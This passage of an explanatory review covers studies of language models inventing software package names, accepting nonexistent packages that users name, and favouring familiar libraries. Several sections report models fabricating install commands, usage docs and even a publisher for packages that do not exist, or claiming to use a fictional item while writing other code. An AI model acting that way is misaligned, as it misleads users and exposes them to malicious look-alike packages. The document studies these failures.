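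Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025, so the newer models in Churilov's test may have seen them in training, which would probably lower those models' rates. The model labelled "DeepSeek V3.2" may have been a later model, because DeepSeek's service returned a later model's identifier during the same period. The test does not cover models released after March 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1.

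### Names that all five models invented

Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42% of the mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). More than half of the 104 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package.

The overlap between the names invented by any two models was moderate. Churilov measured it by dividing the number of invented names that both models gave by the number that either gave. The average was 0.22, and the highest was 0.34, for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Most distinct names still come from only one or a few models, which fits Spracklen and colleagues' finding that models seldom invent the same names. But a small group of shared names recurs so often that it makes up a large part of the invented names users see.

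Some of the 104 names may be correct import names that the checks missed. If a library's import name differs from its package name, every model that knows the library will write the same import statement. A registry lookup won't find that name, so it will look as if the models all invented it. Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier version of the list for this reason. He expects most of the remaining mistakes to be among names that few models produce, which is plausible because his correction covers the most common libraries.

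### Real names that look invented

Version 4 of Churilov's paper corrects errors that made the rates in earlier versions too high. Those versions compared names with registry lists from 2025 and treated many import names as package names. The corrections lowered each model's rate by about a fifth and reduced the shared set from a reported 127 names to 104. The earlier figure was a miscount, because the stored data contained 139 names.

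The table below follows the different names, for Python and JavaScript together, from the earlier versions to version 4.

| Step | Different names |
|---|---|
| Possible inventions in the earlier versions | 3,445 |
| Text that was not a package name, such as file paths | −696 |
| Standard-library and built-in modules | 0 |
| Names that the registry would reject | −231 |
| Import names of real packages | −54 |
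| Packages that existed before the model named them | −161 |
| Undecided | −21 |
| Invented names in version 4 | 2,282 |

Import names account for only 54 of the names removed, but they had the largest effect on the rates because popular libraries are mentioned often. For Haiku 4.5, they made up 189 of the 296 removed mentions. Churilov identified them with a public table that matches about 1,157 common import names to packages. If a model had also used one of these names in an install command, he kept it as a possible invention, since pip would look for a package with exactly that name.

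This correction is incomplete, and the remaining mistakes could make Python look worse than it is. But they cannot easily explain the whole difference between Python and JavaScript in Churilov's results. For them to do so with any of the five models, the count would still have to include at least twice as many import names as he removed.

Dropping names that a registry would reject, such as names containing spaces, suits a study of attacks, because no attacker could register them. But to a user who wants a library, these names are as useless as any other invented name. Some of the 231 dropped names are probably extraction errors, so it is hard to say how much dropping them lowers the rates.

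An old registry list can make a real package look invented if the package appeared after the list was made but before the model named it. A lookup long after the test can make an invented name look real, because someone may have registered it in the meantime. Churilov avoids both errors by comparing dates, as described earlier. When he checked the registries in November 2026, he treated a name as missing only if two lookup methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He still counted 25 of the names as invented even though they now had packages, because, according to the dates, those packages were registered after the test.

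### Why standard-library modules affect only some studies

Djire and colleagues found that counting standard-library modules such as os and json as invented packages can substantially raise the apparent rate of invention in Python. With ordinary settings, their models' average rate was 32.3% with these modules counted and 24.7% without them, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference reached 9.4 points when the models reviewed and revised their own lists. In Ruby, it was never more than 2.5 points.

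Churilov also checked whether standard-library modules had been miscounted as invented packages, and found none among the names he had flagged as possibly invented. The two studies collected names differently. Djire and colleagues told the models to reply only with a list of packages, so a model that would use the standard-library module json could mention it only in that list, and a registry lookup would then count it as invented. Churilov's models wrote code, where json belongs in an import statement.

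But Churilov's method also reads import statements, and about 100,000 answers to Python prompts must contain many imports of standard-library modules. An earlier step in the extraction or checking must have removed these, though he does not explain which. His result shows that the error did not affect his own rates, but it may have affected those in other studies.

Spracklen and colleagues also asked models for lists of packages, and they describe checking the names only against registry lists, so their Python rates may count some standard-library modules as nonexistent packages. The correction for GPT-4 Turbo must be far below 9.4 points, because its entire Python rate was 3.59%. For the open models it could be larger.

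The install commands in their data give a rough idea of how much larger, because a model has little reason to write one for a module that comes with Python. According to their published counts, the open models invented 15.0% of the Python names in install commands and 18.8% of their Python names overall. The comparison is imperfect because models write install commands for only some tasks, but it suggests that most of the names counted as invented for the open models really were invented.

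## What models do when the user asks for a library that does not exist

The rates so far cover names that models invent. A user can also supply a name that does not exist, perhaps after misremembering it or copying it from another chatbot. Suppose the user with the PDF files asks how to extract tables with INVENTED-NAME. The request falsely assumes that the package exists. Any code that uses it is wrong, so the right answer is to point out that the package does not exist and offer a real alternative, such as Docling.

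Models seem to accept false package names from users far more often than they invent them. According to Churilov, DeepSeek V3.2 invents 4.8% of the packages it mentions in response to ordinary requests. In another test, it accepted all 22 of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages that users asked for. A model without retrieval can't be certain that a package does not exist, since someone may have published it after the training cutoff, but it can say that it doesn't recognise the name and suggest looking it up. This ought to be easier than avoiding inventing names, because the false name is already in the prompt when the model starts to answer.

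### A benchmark of impossible requests

For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan wrote a test of 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy. Some name a package, header file or language feature that does not exist. Others ask for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory.

They also wrote 91 controls, which are impossible requests changed slightly to make them possible. In one type, a real Rust crate that does the same job replaces the nonexistent one. A model that refused everything would do well on the impossible requests and badly on the controls.

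All 17 models are open, were released between 2023 and 2026, and have 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Each answered every prompt once, without looking anything up in a registry. All but one ran at a temperature of 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note for each prompt that explained why the request was impossible. It counted an answer as a hallucination if the answer relied on something that does not exist or claimed something that cannot be true, even if the tested model warned that the request was impossible before writing the code. An answer that corrected a misspelled package name and used the real package counted as correct.

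To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 138 answers by hand without seeing its verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched 94% of these labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The 94% may be slightly too high because the team re-examined every disagreement before settling the final labels.

The models hallucinated in 54% of their answers to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The other 15% were correct but not refusals. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

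Only one of the 1,547 answers on the controls was a wrongful refusal, so the models were clearly not too cautious about these tasks. It is less clear how much extra caution would harm users, because the controls probably name mostly popular packages. If so, a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would pass them and still fail users who need an obscure or recent package.

### Which false names models accept

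The models accepted most of the false names that looked like ordinary package names. The table shows how often they hallucinated when the user named something that did not exist.

| Nonexistent item in the request | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI module | 63% | 50% |
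| Java API | 33% | 15% |

With only twelve npm prompts and ten Rust crate prompts, small differences between the rows mean little. But ten of the twelve npm prompts each fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, so the high npm rate is not due to one or two unusually deceptive names.

When the request misspelled the name of a real package, the models hallucinated only 14% of the time. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious and comply with those that look ordinary. The result for misspellings may have a simpler explanation. The correct spelling is far more common in training text, so a model may produce it without detecting the user's mistake. This can't happen with a wholly invented name, which has no correct spelling.

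*Library Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025), which Dasu and colleagues cite, based its tests on developers' queries. It found that misspellings and future-dated requests led models to import libraries that do not exist. This is compatible with the 14% failure rate for misspellings, which is low only compared with the rates for invented names.

### Why larger models do not solve the problem

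Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but they improved less on plausible names.

| Model size (parameters) | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible names and features | npm packages and Rust crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

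Even the modest gain between the last two rows comes mostly from MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated on 31% of the plausible names and features and 50% of the npm packages and Rust crates. The other four large models average about 69% and 94%, which is no real improvement over much smaller models.

gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, which makes them a cleaner comparison. The 120B model hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible names (80% against 79%).

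The benefit of size may be smaller than the table suggests, because compression may have made the smaller models worse. Dasu and colleagues ran the twelve models with up to 32 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the five larger ones at full precision.

It makes sense that size helps more with theory, because textbooks and lecture notes often explain that certain problems have no solution, and a larger model can learn more of this and apply it to new cases. Training text contains almost nothing similar about unregistered package names.

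### How an invented package comes to look documented

One of the npm requests was written as if from a user on a deadline who needed the package dotenv-vault-lite to load environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) from a file. The package did not exist at the time of the test. Anyone could have registered the name since the paper published it, so this example is not a reason to install it.

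DeepSeek V3.2 answered with an install command, a usage example, configuration options, a TypeScript version and a tip never to commit .env files to version control. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on the same prompt.

Much of this answer would be right for dotenv, a real npm package that loads variables from a file. Its options include path, encoding and debug, the three options used in DeepSeek's example. The security tip is also sound for anyone who uses .env files. A reader who recognises these details may take them as evidence that the requested package exists, but the model could have produced them all from text about dotenv.

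MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, but when a user asked about a nonexistent package for cleaning HTML, it described the package as a lightweight library from Microsoft. The invented publisher makes the mistake more dangerous, because a user who trusts Microsoft has less reason to check the package, which would handle untrusted input.

Dasu and colleagues sorted the hallucinated answers into four behaviours:

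- Confident fabrication (66%) gives complete code without any caveat, as in the dotenv-vault-lite answer.
- Hedged compliance (19%) warns that the package may not exist or that the task may be impossible, then supplies the code anyway.
- Task substitution (13%) quietly solves a different problem or drops one of the user's requirements.
- Degenerate output (1.5%) consists of placeholders, repeated text or no answer at all.

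These shares are less reliable than the overall hallucination rate. Among answers that both the judge and the human labellers classed as hallucinations, their behaviour labels matched only 67% of the time. The judge counts an answer as a hallucination if it complies with the request, even if it includes a warning. If a warning were enough to count as a success, the overall hallucination rate would fall from 54% to roughly 44%.

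The three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged in 29% of their hallucinations, while CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B hedged in 4%. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later to act on it. This is plausible, but the correlation across all 17 models is weak (−0.46, p = 0.06) and depends on the less reliable labels.

Users will often discover the mistake when they run the code. In 77% of the hallucinations about plausible names and features, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist, so it would fail. In another 18%, the code could run, and may do what the user wanted, because the model wrote ordinary code with real packages and falsely claimed that it used the fictional item.

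Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had mixed results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that does not reason first, did so on 37%. MiniMax-M3, also a reasoning model, did best of all. But on 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight controls, it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. With a limit eight times as large, it finished 23 of the 28.

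### How the wording of the request matters

Each prompt in the benchmark used one of ten standard wordings. The hallucination rate was 64% when the user asked for an example for internal documentation and 63% when the request was about modernising a service. It was 43% when the user said they were learning the language and 44% when the user asked a "quick question". For requests that mentioned a deadline or an instruction from a tech lead, the rates were 52% and 56% respectively.

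The models accepted false premises more often when the request sounded like settled, routine work. The evidence is moderate. The gap of 21 percentage points between documentation and the two kinds of question has a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of the gap could come from differences between the requests, although the order of the wordings stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the kind of request.

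*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes similar findings from earlier research on health questions, in which models agreed with false claims more often when the user's wording presupposed them more strongly.

The content of the request mattered more than the choice of model, with differences between prompts explaining 34% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models explaining 15%. Someone who switches from the worst of the 17 models to the best will avoid most of the theoretical errors but still often get code for packages that do not exist.

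False premises also appear in questions that were not written to test models. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished these questions from the rest (AUROC 0.50–0.58, where 0.5 is chance).

Asking the models directly whether the questions were sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with false premises 0.84. A user who asked most of the models "is there anything wrong with my question?" would get a weak signal at best.

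### Prompts built from names that models had invented

Dasu and colleagues made up the package names themselves, but Djire and colleagues used names that language models had invented during coding tasks. They collected 1,000 for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript, checked that the names were missing from PyPI and npm, and put them into prompts that told a coding assistant to install and use the package. They reused names from this collection for Ruby and Rust, so each language had 1,000 prompts.

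Under ordinary settings, the paper's eight small open models invented an average of 30% of the packages they mentioned on normal prompts and 73% when the prompt asked for a library that does not exist. The rate rose from 22% to 73% in Python, from 23% to 76% in JavaScript, from 35% to 86% in Ruby and from 38% to 57% in Rust. Gemma 3 4B had the largest average increase, at 58.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the maximum increase as 45 points, but its tables support the higher figure.

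A model with a low rate on normal prompts could still have a high rate when the prompts contained false names. Mistral 7B had the lowest average rate on normal prompts, at 16%, but reached 64% with false names.

Djire and colleagues attribute Rust's lower rate to its strict naming conventions, but their counts suggest another reason. The eight models together gave almost as many nonexistent names in Rust (8,750) as in Ruby (8,962), along with about 7,700 real names in Rust and only 1,500 in Ruby. The real names lower Rust's rate per mention without making false names any less likely to appear. This may also explain why Rust looks relatively safe here but was among the worst cases in the study by Dasu and colleagues, who judged whole answers.

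The rate per mention also leaves out refusals. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B gave only 379 package names for 1,000 JavaScript prompts, so most of its answers contained none. Some of the answers without names may have been refusals and others useless text, but the rate does not distinguish between them. The results are good evidence that small models often repeat a false name, but they do not show how often the models reject one.

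### Closed models

Neither test includes closed models such as Claude or GPT. Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* tested seven of them and three small open models on 30 package names that AI systems are known to invent. Rubino told each model that a teammate had recommended the package and asked for the install command in one line. The table shows how often each closed model gave the command without a warning when it had no tools to check the name.

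| Model | Gave the install command |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 of 30 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 24 of 30 |

These results should be treated with caution. Rubino first published them on the website of DepScope, a package-checking tool that the article promotes, and high failure rates make the tool look more useful. Each model received each name once, in a single wording that left almost no room for a warning. An automatic search for phrases such as "does not exist" and "verify" determined which answers counted as safe. Even so, most of the closed models accepted at least a quarter of the false names, so the problem is not confined to open models.

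The test can't establish Rubino's conclusion that Opus 4.7 can tell real package names from invented ones, because it included no real packages. A model that questioned every unfamiliar name would also have failed on 0 of the 30 names. A result from so few names is also compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

Larger tests of closed models use other kinds of false premise. Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, reports results for *BullshitBench v2*, a set of 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Forty of the questions concern software, and one of the 13 techniques for writing them is to name a plausible framework that does not exist. Three language models graded the answers and agreed about 80% of the time.

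Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three graders, did best, clearly rejecting 91% of the questions. GPT-5.4 rejected 48%, DeepSeek V3.2 13%, and the weakest models 2%. Extra reasoning did not reliably help.

Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly all of the nonsense in Arena's test but gave install commands for 40% of the nonexistent packages in Rubino's. The demand for a one-line answer may explain part of the difference. But the difference also fits the pattern in the open models, which were better at spotting an incoherent or impossible request than a sensible request with a false name in it. *MultiHoax* (2025) similarly says that recent models easily handle many false-premise questions that fooled earlier models, so researchers need subtler examples to test them.

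Anthropic's own models also failed to reject some false premises in a test the company had redesigned to be harder. Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.

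## Why a better option is left off the list

A model can recommend only real packages and still leave out the best one for the job. When it answers without retrieval, it names only a few packages, and a package is included only if its name is likely enough given the request. That likelihood depends on how often the training text mentions the package, whether the package existed before the training cutoff, how the user words the request, and how post-training (the further training that turns a base model into an assistant) changed the range of answers. Researchers have tested some of these causes, but others are still inferences.

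### How often the training text mentions a library

If a model's training text on PDF tables mentions pdfplumber ten times as often as Docling, the model will tend to name pdfplumber more often, even if Docling extracts tables better. Mentions also accumulate over the years, which favours older libraries.

This effect can be strong, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose seven libraries suit a request and account for 40, 25, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 2% of the mentions. A model lists three of them, drawing one at a time in proportion to these shares, without repeats. The rarest library has a 2% chance of coming first. Its chance of coming second is slightly higher, because the first library is no longer in the draw. If the 40% library came first, for example, the rarest has a 2 in 60 chance of coming second, or 3.3%. Averaged over all possible orders, its chance is 2.7% for second place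 and 4.1% for third, so it appears in about 9% of lists.

A user who requests ten independent lists will see the rarest library in at least one of them about 60% of the time. But if the model always lists the three most likely libraries, the rarest will never appear, even if it is the best of the seven.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, by Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), provided the first systematic evidence that models favour familiar libraries. They gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not name the libraries in the reference solutions. They told each model to use at least one external library and collected three answers per task. Each model used only 32–39 different libraries across all its answers, and NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the top three for every model.

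The reference solutions use only 34 libraries, so the overuse of NumPy is better evidence than the count of 32–39. At least one of the eight models used NumPy on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. Individual models did so on 76 to 165 of these tasks.

Using NumPy in these tasks was not necessarily wrong, since a task can have several good solutions. The instruction to use an external library may also have led models to use NumPy for simple arithmetic that Python can do without one. But when Twist and colleagues dropped or softened the instruction for two of the models, those models still mostly used the same libraries.

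The study also compares favoured libraries with alternatives whose GitHub stars were growing faster. Models used pandas in 58% of the benchmark tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88% of answers and FastAPI in 9%.

Star growth is a weak proxy for quality. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and they can do so without installing it. A new project in a fashionable field can gain stars quickly whether or not it suits a particular task. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that stars are an imperfect measure and suggest adding downloads, dependent projects and development activity. The library the models preferred also wasn't always the older one. For distributed computing, they preferred Dask, from 2015, to Celery, from 2009.

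The frequency explanation is an inference, because the companies do not publish the training text and nobody has counted the mentions. It fits the similarity between models from different companies, which presumably learned from much of the same public code. It also fits the behaviour of older recommendation systems. *Dealing with Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems for Third-party Libraries* (2023) reports that several systems built before chat models also favoured popular libraries, because they looked for libraries that other projects already used.

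### Where popularity fails to predict the choice

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, found a similar concentration in the providers (companies and projects) whose services models use in code. They tested seven models in 30 situations, such as sending email or recognising speech, and measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers appear equally often and approaches 1 when one provider appears in nearly all the answers. The median was 0.80. In speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's service.

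The index leaves out any provider that never appeared in the answers for a situation, so it understates the problem for a user whose best option is one of those providers.

Models don't seem to simply reproduce how often people use each service, because their choices don't always roughly follow market share. Microsoft Azure had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the code for cloud hosting, while Amazon appeared in a little over 30%, close to its 32% of the market. The prompts asked for "open-source services", which makes a comparison with paid clouds awkward, but this should have lowered Amazon's share of the code as well as Microsoft's.

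Zhang and colleagues suggest that data selection and later training also influence a model's choice of service, but they don't settle the cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, preferred Google's services in 8 of the 15 situations where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered one. Google may have included many examples of its own services in the training data. But a preference for the developer's own products can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1, from Meta, also preferred Google to Amazon.

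### Whether the library existed before the cutoff

A model without retrieval has no information about libraries released after its training cutoff. A library released shortly before the cutoff is also at a disadvantage, because few people had written about it by then. The cutoff does not explain the omissions in Twist and colleagues' comparisons, though, because Polars dates from 2020 and FastAPI from 2018, and the earliest cutoff among the eight models was September 2021.

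Newer models may overlook new tools less often. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools, using three models and four starter projects. For database work in a JavaScript project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, released in 2019, in 79% of its answers and Drizzle, released in 2022, in the rest. The newer Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time.

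Ong and Vikati attribute such changes to more recent training data. But *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up from their firm, Amplifying, lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models must differ in some other way, perhaps in the mix of training text or in post-training. The change was also measured from at most 15 answers per model, and a Claude model identified the choices in those answers. Amplifying sells similar tests to software vendors, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter.

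Still, these results suggest that current models don't simply pick the oldest and most discussed tool. Redux, a long-established JavaScript library for managing an application's state, was not the main choice in any of the 88 relevant answers. Jest, an established testing tool, was the main choice in 4% of the answers about testing, compared with 59% for the newer Vitest. But a model that defaults to a newer tool can still leave out the option that suits a particular user.

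### How the wording points to one library and not another

Two ways of stating the same need can produce different lists, because a model is more likely to suggest names that appear near the request's words in its training text. Suppose most text about Docling is about converting documents for use by AI systems, while most text about pdfplumber is about extracting tables. The model would then be more likely to suggest pdfplumber for a request to "extract tables from PDF files". It might suggest Docling for "document conversion that preserves tables", though the need is the same. This is an inference from how models work, and nobody appears to have tested it for these two libraries.

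Ong and Vikati tested the effect of wording by phrasing the request for each kind of tool in five ways. On average, 76% of the phrasings led to the same top choice. Chance accounts for some of the variation, because even identical requests in the same project produced the same choice in all three runs only 73% of the time. The effect of wording alone is therefore uncertain.

The surrounding project had a clearer effect. When asked how to deploy an application, Claude Code always chose Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects, but chose Railway in 82% of answers for the Python project. Some of this is sensible adaptation, since the projects need different things from a host. But an option can also be missing because the model treated an incidental detail of the project as a requirement.

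### How post-training narrows the answers

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It may continue with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. Each of these methods can concentrate probability on fewer answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this process in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt at successive stages of training and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, two versions that had been through all three stages kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. By another measure, the number of effectively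 different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

Most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning. The version that learned to reason from answers written by two other models lost 62% of the original variety at this stage. The other version, which also learned from a broader set of examples, had lost 38% by the end of supervised fine-tuning and lost another 23% when it trained on preferred and rejected answers. Karouzos and colleagues think the choice of training examples matters as much as the method, although they did not vary the two independently.

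Losing variety can be an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers. On a set of short Python problems, 38% of the loss of variety remained when they looked only at correct answers, so removing errors explained most of it. On a set of instructions with strict format rules, 83% remained. Both models kept or increased the variety of their vocabulary while the meanings of their answers became more similar. Two answers from a chat model may therefore look different and still recommend the same libraries.

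None of the tasks asked for recommendations, so the effect on lists of libraries is an inference. If post-training squared each library's share in the earlier illustration and rescaled them to total 100%, the most popular library would rise from 40% to 62% and the rarest would fall from 2% to 0.15%. The rarest would then appear in about 1.3% of three-library lists instead of 9%, and the chance of seeing it in at least one of ten lists would drop from 60% to about 12%.

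*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the expected reward is enough to cause this concentration. Suppose answers that recommend pdfplumber earn an average reward of 0.81 and those that recommend Docling earn 0.80. A model trained only to maximise the average reward does best by always recommending pdfplumber, even though the difference is tiny. This hurts users when the favoured answer does not suit them.

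Fine-tuning also does not always make answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the human text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. Further fine-tuning brought the answers closer to that text, whether they had been too varied or not varied enough.

### How few places the list has

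Most users want a short list, which has to leave some options out. The table uses the original shares from the illustration to show how the chance of seeing the rarest library depends on the number of places on the list.

| Libraries listed | Chance in one list | Chance in at least one of ten lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 9% | 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 96% |

Coding agents usually have to choose one tool, because they install it and write code that uses it. Ong and Vikati found few alternatives in Claude Code's answers, an average of 0.97 per answer for Sonnet 4.5, 1.00 for Opus 4.5 and 0.71 for Opus 4.6.

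Zhang and colleagues tested whether different prompts would make the models choose from a wider range of providers. Telling the models to be fair and objective, or to reason step by step, did not significantly reduce the concentration on a few providers. The Gini index, which measures this concentration, fell only when they asked for several versions of the code that used different services. It fell by an average of 0.10, and the answers became much longer. This is direct evidence that the number of options an answer has room for affects the concentration, although the request for different services may also have contributed.

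Sometimes the model writes a feature itself instead of choosing a library. In Amplifying's follow-up, Claude Fable 5 did this in 21% of its choices, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5 wrote its own cache (temporary storage for results that a program will need again) in 57% of the relevant answers, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. All 16 of Fable 5's caches came with a note naming Redis, a widely used data store, as a later replacement. For a small program that runs as a single process, a few lines of custom code may well be better than an extra dependency.

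Coding agents use many different libraries in real projects, an apparent exception to the narrow choice, but in most cases they are probably using libraries that the project's developers had already chosen. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed, and found 3,988 different external libraries in the code. But the changes covered 1,832 projects in four programming languages, and only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency. When agents did add dependencies, the 2,128 additions included 1,119 different libraries, though much of this variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects.

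### Unknown, or known but not volunteered

The PDF answer that omits Docling could come from a model that never learned about the library, or from one that could describe it accurately but did not name it. The first model needs outside information about Docling, whereas the user may only need to ask the second a different question.

An answer sometimes shows that the model knows an option it did not choose. Fable 5 never chose SendGrid for sending email, but named it in 55% of those answers. It is harder to tell whether a model knows an option it never names. Fable 5 never mentioned Redux in its answers about managing state, but Amplifying still classes it as "known, not chosen". That is almost certainly right for such a famous library, but the answers alone can't prove it.

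A simple test separates the two cases, with search and other tools switched off:

1. Make the original request in at least ten new conversations without naming any library, and note whether Docling appears.
2. In another new conversation, name Docling and ask for details that its name does not reveal, such as which function converts a file and what formats it can export. Check the answers against the documentation, and ask the same questions about a few invented names.
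3. In a further conversation, repeat the original request and ask the model to choose between Docling and the libraries it listed before.

If Docling never appears in the first step but the model describes it correctly in the second, the model has information about the library but doesn't suggest it unprompted. Vague or generic answers about Docling would suggest that the model has no useful information about it. The invented names are necessary because a model can write convincing documentation for a package that doesn't exist, as the tests with false package names showed.

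The third step shows whether the model picks Docling when it is named. If the model still picks pdfplumber, its training may have led it to rank pdfplumber higher, rightly or wrongly. The user should vary the order of the names, since mentioning a new one may suggest that the user wants it. Ten conversations may be too few for the first step. In the illustration, a library with a 9% chance of appearing in each list would be absent from all ten lists about 40% of the time, and from all of thirty lists about 6% of the time.

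Twist and colleagues ran a similar test. They asked their eight models to rank the best libraries for five projects, and compared the rankings with the libraries the models used when they wrote the code. At least seven of the eight ranked FastAPI in their top three for a web server, so unfamiliarity with FastAPI doesn't explain why only three ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked FastAPI first, but used Flask in 69% of its answers and FastAPI in 23%.

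The two rankings were significantly correlated in only 9 of 40 comparisons. This count exaggerates the disagreement, because there is almost nothing to rank when a model uses the same library every time. For the database project, all eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their answers, yet none of those comparisons was significant.

Another experiment shows that a model can apply such knowledge if the prompt makes it state it first, though the experiment tested only two models and only their choice of programming language. GPT-4o-mini wrote Python every time it was asked to start a fast trading platform, even though it ranked C++ first when asked for the best languages. When the prompt told it to list suitable languages before writing the code, it used C++ every time.

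### When the familiar option is the right one

Preferring well-known libraries has advantages. Users have had time to find a mature library's bugs, and it usually has more documentation and more answered questions. It is also more likely to work with a project's other libraries and to be familiar to new team members. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the external libraries recommended by models had a median age of more than seven years. Most of the recommended libraries had therefore lasted, though the models may also have been slow to adopt better ones.

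Another reason to choose a familiar library is that models are better at using it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that AI systems completed programming tasks far more reliably with dominant frameworks than with less common combinations. With some of the less common combinations, many tasks took more than five attempts or never succeeded. An otherwise slightly better library may therefore be a worse choice for someone who depends on a model to write and repair the code. If models rarely use a library, future models will also have fewer examples of it to learn from, so the advantage of familiar libraries partly sustains itself.

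Correcting for popularity can go too far. *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a system that penalises the most used libraries. Such a penalty makes the list more varied, but a less popular library is not necessarily a better one.

The popular choice is also the best one when it meets all the user's requirements and no alternative is better by enough to justify the effort of adopting it. This is common for routine tasks, especially if the project already uses the popular library. It is less likely when the user has an unusual requirement or a newer method clearly outperforms the older ones. In Soric and colleagues' tests, PyMuPDF located tables in geological reports almost as well as Docling, so a user who already knows PyMuPDF has little reason to switch for that job. But pdfplumber did far worse than Docling on papers typeset with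 LaTeX, so already knowing pdfplumber is a poor reason to keep using it on those papers.

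## Measuring what a list leaves out

The package hallucination rate cannot detect omissions because it covers only the names a model gives. When Djire and colleagues average the rate over prompts, they count an answer without names as 0% invented, so a model that answered every request with an empty list would get a perfect score despite being useless.

In a less extreme case, they tried a decoding method in which a second model supplies the next token whenever the first has low confidence. This lowered the average rate of invented names in Python from 24.7% to 21.3%, but the models produced 17,628 names instead of 79,965, or about 77% fewer valid names. Some of the lost names may have been unsuitable for their tasks, and the hallucination rate can't show whether the lists got better or worse.

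### Scoring the list and the best option

To detect omissions, an evaluator has to compare the answer with a reference set. The five-name answer to the PDF request has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model can't score well by listing one safe name or by adding dozens of guesses. The table compares five possible answers.

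| Answer to the PDF request | Invented | Precision | Recall | F1 | Docling listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No names | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 | no |
| tabula-py, camelot-py and pdfplumber | 0% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | no |
| Original five names | 20% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | no |
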